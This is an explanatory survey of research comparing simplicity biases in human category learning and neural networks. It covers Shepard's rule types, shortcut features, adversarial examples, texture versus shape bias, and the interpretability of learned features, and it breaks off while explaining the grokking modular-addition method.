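When "yes" and "no" are equally common, always giving the same answer is no better than guessing, so the simplest useful rule depends on a single property. In *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 87 people classified cartoon bees with three yes-or-no properties. One property predicted the right answer for most bees, but none did for all of them. Both people and small networks learned to classify the bees that fitted the one-property rules before the others.

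The researchers also tracked the sensitivity of the rule each person was using. This is difficult because random guesses have an average sensitivity of about 1.5, the same as the rule "at least two of the three". So they inferred the rule in use on each trial with a statistical model that assumes each person switches between a few rules. The sensitivity of both these inferred rules and the networks' answers rose during learning.

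Afterwards, participants classified bees with one property hidden. Those who had relied on a particular property during learning tended to rely on it again. This suggests that an early simple rule can influence how people generalise even after they have learned a better one. But the result comes from 20 people and doesn't cover networks.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched people and networks much more closely. In their first experiment, 207 people learned a Type V rule about cartoon bugs. One property, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Participants completed 240 trials with feedback, then 16 without.

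Each person had one of three training orders. In the first, exceptions rose block by block from none to half the trials. The second reversed this order, and the third kept exceptions at a constant 25 per cent of trials. The researchers trained one network for each person on the same sequence of trials. Each network had 32 hidden units and very small starting weights, and took one gradient step after each trial.

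To identify strategies, the researchers compared the answers in each block with those expected from nine fixed strategies and from random guessing. The table gives the percentage of people and networks in each category at the final test. The last column combines guessing, constant answers and rules based on the wrong property. For networks, its values are 100% minus the other two columns.

| Training order | Learner | One-property rule | Rule with exceptions | Anything else |
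|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase | People | 22.2 | 65.3 | 12.5 |
| | Networks | 19.4 | 51.4 | 29.2 |
| Constant 25 per cent | People | 30.2 | 44.4 | 25.4 |
| | Networks | 39.7 | 41.3 | 19.0 |
| Exceptions decrease | People | 56.9 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| | Networks | 58.3 | 29.2 | 12.5 |

Training order affected people and networks in the same direction. Starting with the simple cases helped both learn the exceptions, and ending with the simple cases left most people and most networks using the one-property rule. The results in the last column match less well. People were least likely to use some other strategy when exceptions increased, whereas networks were most likely to do so then.

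People and networks also learned in a similar order. With a constant share of exceptions, 47.6 per cent of people were using the one-property rule in the third block, while 25.4 per cent had included the exceptions. Early in training, both people and networks classified fewer of the exceptions correctly than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they must often have been applying the simple rule to bugs that break it.

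A network should do this because part of a Type V rule is a single property. Code each property as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and let x₁ be the property in the simple rule. The Type V rule is then

½x₁ − ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

With the example kernel from the previous section, a network learns the first term three times as fast as the terms with two properties, and nine times as fast as the last. For the two exceptions, only the first of the four terms has the wrong sign. But it initially grows faster than the other three combined (0.5625 against 0.4375 per unit of time), so the network gets the exceptions wrong at first.

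Some of the agreement between the learning curves comes from fitting. The researchers tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise in the hidden units, and also fitted a lapse rate, the share of answers replaced by a coin toss. They kept the combination that came closest to people's average accuracy across all three orders. Their lapse rate was 0.30, so a network that had learned the rule perfectly would score 85 per cent. The effect of training order is less likely to be due to fitting, because gradually adding exceptions helped networks learn them in 34 of the 35 combinations. The effect also remained when every network received an extra block with the same mix of bugs before the test.

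If gradually adding exceptions helps learners give up an overly simple rule, it should help most when earlier experience has encouraged them to ignore the other properties. The second experiment tested this prediction with a new group of 1,027 people, who first classified a different set of bugs, either by a single property or by the "exclusive or" of two. They then learned the Type V rule with either a gradually increasing or a constant share of exceptions. The networks kept the learning rate and noise from the first experiment, and the researchers fitted only a new lapse rate for each phase.

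Gradually adding exceptions improved networks' accuracy on those exceptions by 5.1 percentage points when the networks had first learned a one-property rule, and by 1.8 points when they had first learned "exclusive or". People also benefited more after one-property training. Gradually adding exceptions raised the share of people who used the full rule in the last block from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent after one-property training, and from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after "exclusive or".

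After one-property training, the networks' hidden units represented the eight bugs almost along a single line, while "exclusive or" training left the representations spread over about three directions. When the researchers froze the hidden layer, the order of training still helped, but it no longer mattered which rule the network had learned first. The effect of the first rule therefore depended on changes in the internal features. The researchers couldn't inspect people's internal features this way, so they used reaction times. Some people slowed down more than others when the relevant property changed, which suggests that they were attending mainly to it. These people later benefited more from the gradual order.

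This is the best evidence so far that people and networks can be biased toward the same simple rule and move away from it in similar ways. But the match was imperfect, because the gradual order made people slightly better on the bugs that follow the rule and networks slightly worse, though networks were no longer worse after the extra block. Another limitation is that the main task always used a Type V rule.

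### Types II and IV

On a Type V rule, a network that learns insensitive functions first and a person who tests one property at a time would both start with a single property, so Type V results cannot show whether people and networks do so for the same reason. Types II ("red and large, or neither") and IV ("at least two of the three") are more informative, because knowing a single property helps with Type IV but not with Type II.

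We can use the example kernel to predict how quickly a simple network learns each type. The table shows how much of each rule consists of single properties, pairs of properties and all three together, and how long the squared error takes to halve.

| Type | Single properties | Pairs | All three | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| IV | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.44 |
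| III | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.51 |
| V | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.86 |
| II | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| VI | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.77 |

The network learns Type IV in about half the time it takes to learn Type II, while people in the classic experiment learned Type II faster. Nosofsky, Gluck, Palmeri, McKinley and Glauthier (1994) partly replicated that experiment and found the same order. They also collected learning curves detailed enough to test computer models against.

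One such model was ALCOVE, which Kruschke presented as an account of the course of human category learning. ALCOVE is an exemplar model, so it relies on resemblance to stored examples. Each property has an attention strength, which controls how much a difference in that property reduces the resemblance. Learning adjusts both the attention strengths and the links between stored examples and categories. (This attention is unrelated to the averaging that transformers do.)

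We can add attention of this kind to the kernel calculation. Suppose the three properties start with one unit of attention each. A Type II rule never depends on shape, so the learner can move shape's unit to colour and size, giving each 1.5. A difference in shape then has no effect on the resemblance, while a difference in colour or size multiplies it by 2⁻¹·⁵, or 0.35, instead of 0.5. The time to halve the error for Type II falls from 0.92 to 0.41, slightly less than the 0.44 for Type IV. Shifting attention in this way cannot help with Type IV, because a Type IV rule depends on all three properties.

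These times depend on a kernel chosen for simplicity, but Kruschke's work on human data supports the same conclusion. *Human Category Learning* compares ALCOVE with a standard network trained by backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients in a network with several layers. It reports that ALCOVE reproduces several features of human learning that the standard network does not, and argues that a model of human learning needs to learn which dimensions matter.

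Kruschke, in *Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization*, also found that people learn categories defined by one dimension much more easily than categories that combine two. There is no obvious reason why a standard network would do the same. If its starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, they favour no direction, so plain gradient descent does equally well on average when all the inputs are rotated. A boundary along one dimension is therefore no easier to learn than the same boundary turned by 45 degrees. ALCOVE attaches its attention strengths to particular dimensions, which sets the directions of those dimensions apart from others.

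ALCOVE also learns by using gradient descent to reduce its errors, so gradient descent alone doesn't explain the difference. Two systems trained the same way can learn different rules easily because they represent and compare objects differently.

People don't always differ from networks in this way either. The order in the table is the one Pape and colleagues propose for people who cannot attend to the properties separately. These people resemble the simple network more than they resemble the participants in the classic experiment.

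Recent networks may also differ from the ones Kruschke tested. The networks in the 2026 experiments started with tiny weights, and after training on a problem that depended on one property, their internal features were mostly insensitive to the other two. This has an effect similar to attention. But the experiments did not include Type IV, so they don't show whether such a network would learn Type II before Type IV.

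### Choosing the less flexible hypothesis

A hypothesis can also be called simple if it allows few possibilities. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a preprint with public reviews in eLife, tested whether people prefer such hypotheses. Participants saw ten dots, described as seeds from a single flower, and two shapes representing flower beds, and had to decide which bed the flower was in.

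Suppose one bed is a point and the other is a line one unit long, and the centre of the dots lies halfway between the point and the middle of the line. Both beds fit equally well if we compare only the nearest position on each. But the flower could be anywhere along the line, and most positions there are further from the dots, so the line's flexibility makes it less probable when we average over all positions. If each dot scatters around the flower with a standard deviation of one unit, the point has a probability of 51 per cent after one dot and 59 per cent after ten.

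The researchers split this penalty into four parts. Dimensionality is the number of ways a hypothesis can vary, which is zero for a point and one for a line. Volume is the number of distinguishable possibilities it allows, so a longer line has more volume. Boundary applies when the best position is at the end of a line, and robustness depends on how the shape curves near the best position. They estimated people's sensitivity to each part, meaning how strongly it affected their choices compared with distance. A sensitivity of 0 means someone ignores that part, and 1 is the ideal weight.

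In one version, 202 people judged which bed the flower was in. In another, 201 different people judged which shape was closer to the centre of the dots, so flexibility should have had no effect.

| Part of the penalty | Asked where the flower was | Asked which shape was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
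| Robustness | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

People still preferred the less flexible shape when the instructions made flexibility irrelevant, although the effect of dimensionality was about half as large. The researchers also trained 50 networks on each version of the task. Networks trained to find the flower's bed learned sensitivities close to the ideal, while networks trained to choose the closer shape had sensitivities near zero.

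One reviewer questioned whether sensitivity to these quantities means that people prefer simpler shapes, and pointed out that the study used only four combinations of shapes. The researchers replied that people did favour the simpler shape when both fitted equally well, and that boundary and robustness took many values as the dots moved, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be useful. Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties during the task and suggested that they might use rough shortcuts. The low sensitivity to volume, which is generally the hardest part to calculate, would fit this explanation.

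The comparison with networks is also uneven, because the networks learned each version from its correct answers, while people mainly had instructions, a short practice session and feedback after every 100 trials. People might have lost the preference too if they had trained as much on the second version.

This task measures simplicity by the flexibility of the hypotheses a learner chooses between. Simplicity bias in networks concerns the function the network itself learns, which here takes in two shapes and some dots and returns a choice. "Choose the closer shape" is a simple function, arguably simpler than one that also corrects for flexibility. The networks' near-zero sensitivities are therefore compatible with a strong bias toward simple functions.

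### Language models and networks with a built-in prior

Language models can learn a new concept from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. Wang and colleagues tested this with an invented word, "bnik". Each example stated how many apples there were, how many Alice had, and whether she had "bnik" of them. After 20 examples, the model had to say whether "bnik" applied to a new pair of numbers. They measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" uses one operator, and "between 5 and 10" uses three.

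The researchers tested four models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families on 18 concepts at each of five levels of complexity. As complexity rose from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 90 to 74 per cent for the largest Qwen model. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each correlation was based on only five averages, and the one for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance.

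The study didn't test people on the same concepts, and it has two limits as evidence of a human-like preference. Twenty examples leave more uncertainty about a concept with several thresholds than about one with a single threshold, so even an ideal learner might do worse on complex concepts. The researchers' language also has no symbol for even numbers, so "an even number of the apples" doesn't count as simple, although people can state it in a few words.

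These models are from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Wang and colleagues warn that newer models may not show the same pattern. If a newer model learned all these concepts perfectly, its accuracy would no longer show which concepts were simpler for it. Language models also learn from text written by people, so a preference for human-like concepts could come from that text and be only weak evidence about gradient descent in general.

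Marinescu and colleagues gave networks a human-like preference on purpose. They drew 10,000 concepts from Goodman and colleagues' model, which favours short formulas, and used them to find good starting weights. Their method, called meta-training, minimises

Σ L_new(θ − α∇L_seen(θ))

where L_seen is the loss on the examples of a concept that the network learns from and L_new is the loss on its test examples. The formula takes one gradient step on the first set and then measures the result on the second. Meta-training therefore searches for starting weights from which a few ordinary steps lead to the right concept, and this is easiest for the kinds of concept that the model produces often.

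The researchers compared these networks with data from earlier experiments on people. In one experiment, participants learned to classify nine objects with four properties and then classified all 16 possible objects. The meta-trained network's answers explained 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers, while a standard network's explained none. Meta-trained networks also reproduced the classic order of difficulty for the six types. Like people, they learned one classification more easily than another that a weighted sum could separate.

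After only one pass through the examples, the standard network gave every object the same probability of belonging to the first category, 52 per cent. It had hardly learned anything, so its score of zero doesn't show that its preferences were unlike people's. Standard networks that had 240 trials to learn a Type V rule behaved much more like people.

The meta-trained networks matched people's answers less well on concepts that seldom appeared in the meta-training because they need longer formulas. One such concept was a Type II rule with an extra property, which depends on whether two properties are both present or both absent. On this rule, the networks explained 56 per cent of the variation in people's final answers, compared with 95 per cent for the original model.

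The result shows that ordinary gradient descent can learn concepts in a human-like way if it starts from suitable weights. It doesn't suggest that networks have a human-like preference without this preparation, because the researchers chose the concepts to create that preference.

### From labelled properties to images and text

Shepard's six types of rule classify objects with only three properties, which limits how much people and networks can differ in ranking them. Nearly any measure of simplicity puts the one-property rule first, and most learners find parity hardest, so only the order of the other four types is very informative. That order varies between groups of people and between networks. With more properties, measures of simplicity can differ much more, as they did for the parity of 21 properties.

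In most of these tasks, learners also saw every object during training. The tasks therefore provide good evidence about the order in which people and networks learn, but less about which rule either would choose when many rules fit the examples, as is nearly always the case with real images and text.

The most serious difference is that the researchers chose the properties in advance. In the 2026 experiments, each network received three numbers, one for each property that people could see in the drawings. People and networks therefore worked with the same properties, and a rule that was short for one was likely to be short for the other. A network trained on photographs has to form its own features, and a rule that is simple in terms of those features may have no short description using properties that people recognise.

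Even the cartoon bugs could pose a different problem for a network that received them as pixels. In words, "the ones with long antennae" is no more complicated than "the ones with stripes". But suppose that changing the body pattern changes 900 pixels and changing the antennae changes 30, each by the same amount. A kernel that compares images pixel by pixel has an eigenvalue 30 times as large for the body pattern, so a network with this kernel would take 30 times as long to learn a rule about antennae. The experiments on people avoided such imbalances by randomly choosing which visible property defined the rule for each participant.

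## Visual features that networks use and people overlook

A network that learns its own features from photographs can usually find several that predict the label. Photographs of gulls, for example, tend to show water as well as a certain bill and plumage. A network that relies on the water will classify most of them correctly but fail on a gull in a car park. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the labels in the training data but not in other settings.

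### Predictivity and availability

The two quantities that Paren varied, a feature's predictivity and its availability (how easily a network can extract it), also help explain shortcuts. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data sets in which they could vary each independently.

Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One number, z_s, is the potential shortcut, and the other, z_c, is the core feature. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, so μ determines the feature's predictivity. A μ of 1.28 makes the guess right 90 per cent of the time, and a μ of 1.04 makes it right 85 per cent of the time. The network doesn't see the two numbers directly. Its input is

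x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. A larger α_s makes the shortcut leave a bigger mark on the input. This makes it more available, but no more predictive.

An ideal classifier would ignore α, because multiplying a feature by a constant adds no information. With predictivities of 85 and 90 per cent, and the correlation that the researchers built in, it would still give the shortcut about 40 per cent as much weight as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did, and called this difference the network's shortcut bias.

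When both features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they could rely on it more even though it was less predictive. On the same data, deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available feature. Networks with ReLU or tanh units also had a larger bias than networks without activation functions, which were relatively unbiased.

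They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using the kernel approximation. Without activation functions, availability creates no preference between the features. With ReLUs, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. A feature whose μ is 20 per cent smaller can therefore dominate if its α is more than 25 per cent larger. The derivation approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples vary little within each class, so these figures are only a rough guide to real networks.

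In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels, as the body pattern of the cartoon bugs does. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square, and coloured each shape according to one of the hidden numbers. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive.

The researchers found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a collection of images that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. Networks trained to classify the birds relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. When the researchers enlarged the birds, or removed patches or colour from the background, the networks made fewer mistakes on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

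### Networks that use only the simpler part

The number of pixels in a feature is a poor guide to the complexity of the rule that uses it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other. One piece is enough if all the positive examples have high values of the feature and all the negative ones have low values, but the boundary needs four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

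The researchers also made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. A network could tell the classes apart by the digit, the vehicle or both. The researchers judged the digit to be the simpler feature by intuition, not by counting pieces.

Two tests showed which part of the image a trained network used. The first replaced the digit in each test image with one from a randomly chosen image and left the vehicle alone, so the digit gave no information about the label. The second replaced the vehicle and left the digit. With random digits, four different image networks could no longer separate the classes better than chance. With random vehicles, their answers stayed the same and their confidence hardly changed. The networks had not used the vehicles at all, although one of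 them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

A person would probably also notice the digit first, and ignoring the vehicle does no harm as long as the digit always gives the right answer. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable. In a data set of plain numbers, one feature needed a single boundary piece but could give the right answer only 95 per cent of the time, while several others needed six pieces and were always right. Small networks still used only the simple feature. They got more than 98 per cent of the training examples right but only about 95 per cent of new ones, which suggests that they memorised many of the cases the simple feature left undecided instead of using a feature that would have classified them correctly.

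The researchers tried many settings of SGD without removing the preference, and increasing the number of complex features did not help on their other data sets. They also proved that, in a small version of the problem, a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simple feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to a much broader class of data, for infinitely wide networks. If a single feature can separate the classes with a straight boundary, the network ends up using only that feature, even if many others would also work. The proof requires the features to be independent within each class, which is rarely true of the contents of a photograph.

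### Predictive features that people don't perceive

People can see both the digit and the vehicle, so they can understand what the network chose, but they can't see some other predictive features. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter real features of the data. Many researchers had regarded the mistakes as flaws in the networks.

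They call a feature *f* useful if it is correlated with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image:

average of [ min over small changes δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature can be predictive without being robust or easy to see. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 brightness values, and each value is on average 0.03 standard deviations above its overall mean for one class and 0.03 below it for the other. A guess from any one value is right about 51 per cent of the time. If the values vary independently, a guess from their sum is right 95 per cent of the time. But an adversary who moves every value 0.06 standard deviations towards the other class reduces that to 5 per cent. The example exaggerates the gain from combining values, because neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent.

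If some pixel values are higher for the first class and others are lower, the feature looks like faint noise spread over the image, but as a function it is only a weighted sum. Spectral bias is a preference for functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. It doesn't depend on how fine the pattern looks in the image, so it doesn't rule out such a feature.

To test their claim, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong to a person. They took each photograph in an ordinary training set, say one of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat". They changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

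The new network classified the ordinary photographs with good accuracy. It should have learned nothing useful about real cats if the small changes had only exploited flaws in the original network. In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random, so the visible animal gave almost no information about them. In another, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible animals in this second version would have got the test photographs wrong, but the new network still did much better than chance.

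Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these results but showed that they don't cover every adversarial example. They trained several copies of a network from different random starts. If a change that fooled one copy hardly affected the others, they concluded that it exploited a blind spot of that copy rather than a feature of the data. They then made examples of this kind and applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes. About 86 per cent went back to their correct labels, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong labels about 95 per cent of the time.

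Many of the weakest successful attacks used such blind spots, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes, so the newer result narrows their claim but doesn't overturn it.

It is less clear how strange these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with features that people recognise, and may be easier to interpret than the pixel changes suggest. For instance, a small pattern that looks like noise on its own might usually occur with a recognisable part of an object.

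*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because they can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. A better display could solve the first problem by making the pattern visible, but it would not solve the second. Even a clearly visible pattern isn't readable unless a person can say briefly when it is present.

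### Texture and shape

Networks use some features that people can easily see but give little weight. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, while people rely mainly on shape. For example, a hairless cat has a cat's outline, but its wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's, so a network that relies on texture may misclassify it.

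Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on a version of ImageNet with altered image styles, and these networks relied more on shape. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". If so, people and networks might use the same features after learning from the same kind of images.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this by teaching people and networks the same new categories. The objects were made of coloured patches, grouped into bars that formed a larger shape. There were five categories, so guessing was right 20 per cent of the time. Each category had its own shape and a second feature that predicted the category perfectly. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or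 the colour of the whole object.

At regular intervals, the researchers showed test objects with only one of the two features, or with the shape of one category and the second feature of another. When the second feature was patch location, bar colour or patch size, people relied on shape and did no better than guessing without it. A convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet favoured the second feature.

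The researchers then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, which made it less predictive than the second feature. The network came to rely almost entirely on the second feature. People in the same three experiments kept relying on shape and still scored between 18 and 24 per cent without it. Only the colour of the whole object competed with shape. When both were fully predictive, 12 of 25 people used shape and 13 used colour. When shape was less reliable, 7 of a new group of 25 used it. Like Shah and colleagues' networks, most people learned one feature and neglected the other.

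Shape may have distracted people from the other features, so Malhotra and colleagues ran further experiments without any predictive shape. In the last of these, they told people which kind of feature to look for, showed them two examples, offered a larger bonus and displayed each image for three seconds instead of one.

| Only predictive feature | Accuracy when people had to find it | Result when people knew what to look for |
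|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% | Not tested |
| Average size of patches | 52.4% | Above chance |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% | At chance |
| Location of one coloured patch | 17.5% | At chance |

The network learned all four. So people differ from the network both in continuing to use a shape that predicts less well and in failing to learn other features that the network learns.

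The failure is interesting because these features are easy to put into words. "A red patch near the top left" is a short description that anyone could check. But people had to work out five such descriptions from examples and remember them all, and Malhotra and colleagues think the demands on memory explain the difficulty. They didn't tell people the complete rule for each category, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have trouble applying the rules. It also had only ten people in each group and 300 training images, so it doesn't show that people could never learn them.

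These experiments used convolutional networks of 2022 or earlier, and current vision systems may weigh shape and texture differently.

### When a more complex feature pays for itself

Shah and colleagues' networks ignored a perfect feature in favour of a simpler one that was sometimes wrong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network should make this choice and when it should switch. It uses two-part description length, which charges for both a rule and its errors. For a rule *p* and N training examples, the expected total is

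L(p) + N × h(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and h(p) the average number needed to give the correct label once the rule is known. Only the second part grows with the number of examples, so a more complex rule becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

(L_complex − L_simple) / (h_simple − h_complex)

Suppose that an object's colour predicts its label correctly 75 per cent of the time, its shape always does, and the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.81 bits per example, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description once there are more than about 1,230 examples. If colour is right 95 per cent of the time, the corrections take only 0.29 bits per example, and the switch comes at about 3,490 examples. The account therefore predicts a later switch when the shortcut is more accurate or the alternative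 is more complex.

The prediction depends on L(p), which Marty and colleagues estimate from how quickly a network learns. They train a network on larger and larger samples in which only one feature predicts the label. At each stage, they count how many more bits the network needs to encode the next labels than it needs at the end of training. The sum of these extra bits is the estimated length of the rule. A feature is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

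They tested the account on networks trained to classify handwritten digits as below five or at least five. In one task, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. The researchers trained separate networks on data sets of different sizes, then measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more, they relied on shape. The change happened near the predicted size, but it was gradual rather than the sudden jump the theory predicts.

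In another task, the researchers made 15 per cent of the labels disagree with the digit. The colour had one meaning in half the images and the opposite meaning in the rest, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also had a column of black and white pixels at its edge, which held one of 100 random patterns. Fifty patterns went with each meaning of the colour, so a network that memorised all 100 could combine the pattern with the colour and get every label right. Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the pattern and colour when they had a lot.

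The researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switch points. This is impressive, but L(p) already measures how easily the same kind of network learns each feature. The result shows that ease of learning, measured separately for each feature, predicts which one a network will use when several compete, but not that networks are biased toward rules that are short in any language a person would use.

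In the second task, more data made the network's rule harder to interpret. A person can describe a digit rule in a few words, but would have to list 100 patterns of 32 pixels to state the rule that replaces it. Collecting more data helps a network stop using a bad shortcut, but it can also replace a feature that people recognise with a long list of arbitrary details.

The account may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on the simple feature. That feature left only a tenth of the examples undecided, which adds about 0.1 bits per example to the description of the data. A more complex rule that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe would then need 10,000 examples to make up the difference. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the complex feature when it is the only one available, but too small for the network to use it instead of the simple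 one. However, Marty and colleagues tested only small networks on simple images and considered rules that use separate features, so it is uncertain how well the account would predict which of several overlapping features a network uses in photographs.

### Training data or the learner's bias

If networks differed from people only because of their training data, better data would be enough to make them use the features people use. Experiments that change only the data offer some support for this idea. Changing the style of the training images made networks rely more on shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found a similar effect with realistic image distortions, and suggested that the difference from people might come mainly from the data.

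Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist adversarial changes and built new images that kept the features it used but made others unhelpful. A second network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than one trained the same way on the originals.

The improvement was limited, though. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the second network classified only 2 per cent of images correctly under an attack that could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A network trained directly against such attacks classified 61.6 per cent correctly. The researchers found that the filtered images still contained predictive features that small changes could reverse, so the filter had not removed everything that people overlook.

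The data can't fully explain the networks' reliance on the shortcut. When Hermann and colleagues trained different networks on exactly the same examples, deeper networks relied more on the shortcut, and so did networks with nonlinear units. The ideal classifier was also the same, so the extra reliance must have come from the learner. The data determined how predictive each feature was and how strongly it appeared in the input (its availability), while the architecture affected how far availability overrode predictivity.

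Malhotra and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret, because their participants had a lifetime of experience with objects that they could recognise by shape. The researchers tried to give a network similar experience by pre-training it on the style-changed images. The network relied more on shape at first, but switched to another feature when that feature became more predictive. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. The frozen layers must still have carried information about the other features, so learning to use shape did not stop the network from detecting them, although it apparently did stop people.

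Even a network that uses shape may not represent it as people do. People are particularly sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained to classify large sets of objects lacked this sensitivity. A person and a network can therefore both pass a test for "shape" and still respond differently when someone rearranges the parts.

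## Why an easily learned internal feature can be hard to read

A network computes many features of its own besides those visible in an image. Gradient descent may find such a feature easily, yet a person who examines it may have no idea what it responds to. Some are sums of too many small terms to list. Others are part of a calculation method people don't use, share their units with unrelated features, or respond to something people have no word for.

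### Testing a description

To test whether a feature is readable, a person or a language model looks at inputs that strongly activate it and writes a short description of what the inputs have in common. A second person or model, given only the description, predicts how active the feature will be on new inputs. The score is how closely the predictions match the feature's real activity.

The score depends on which new inputs the testers choose. Suppose a feature is active only on years, which occur in 1 per cent of passages, but the description is "numbers", which occur in 5 per cent. If half the test passages activate the feature and the other half are a random sample of the rest, the description is right for 98 per cent of them, because few of the random passages contain a number. In ordinary text, however, only one in five passages with numbers would activate the feature. Ordinary text alone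 is also a poor test, because the feature is active so rarely that the description "never active" would be right for 99 per cent of passages.

A description can also predict when a feature is active without explaining what the network uses it for. To find that out, researchers change the feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

### Many small terms

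Take again a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 brightness values, which networks learn easily. Suppose the values vary independently, and the weights are all the same size but have no pattern in their signs. Someone who knew 30 of the weights could predict the sum with a correlation of only √(30/3,072), or about 0.1. They would need to know about 2,490 weights to reach a correlation of 0.9.

A long sum can still be readable if a few weights account for most of its variation, or if the weights form a pattern such as "positive at the top, negative at the bottom". The predictive image patterns that people overlook can have neither property.

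Explanations of language models can have the same problem even when each part has a label. Researchers often look for a circuit, the set of connected parts that carries out a particular task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that one earlier method could explain a model's behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Nobody could use a description that long to predict what the model will do.

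### An unfamiliar method

Other features have a short description, but only in terms of a method that few people would think of. The best-known example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Such delayed generalisation is called grokking.

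The method that the network learned is easier to follow on a clock with 12 hours. Each hour *a* has an angle of 30*a* degrees from the top, and the cosine and sine of the angle give its position on the dial. To add two hours, the method adds their angles A and B, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 + 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine for 2. The calculation doesn't need a separate step to check whether the total has gone past 12, because angles that differ by a full turn have the same cosine and sine.

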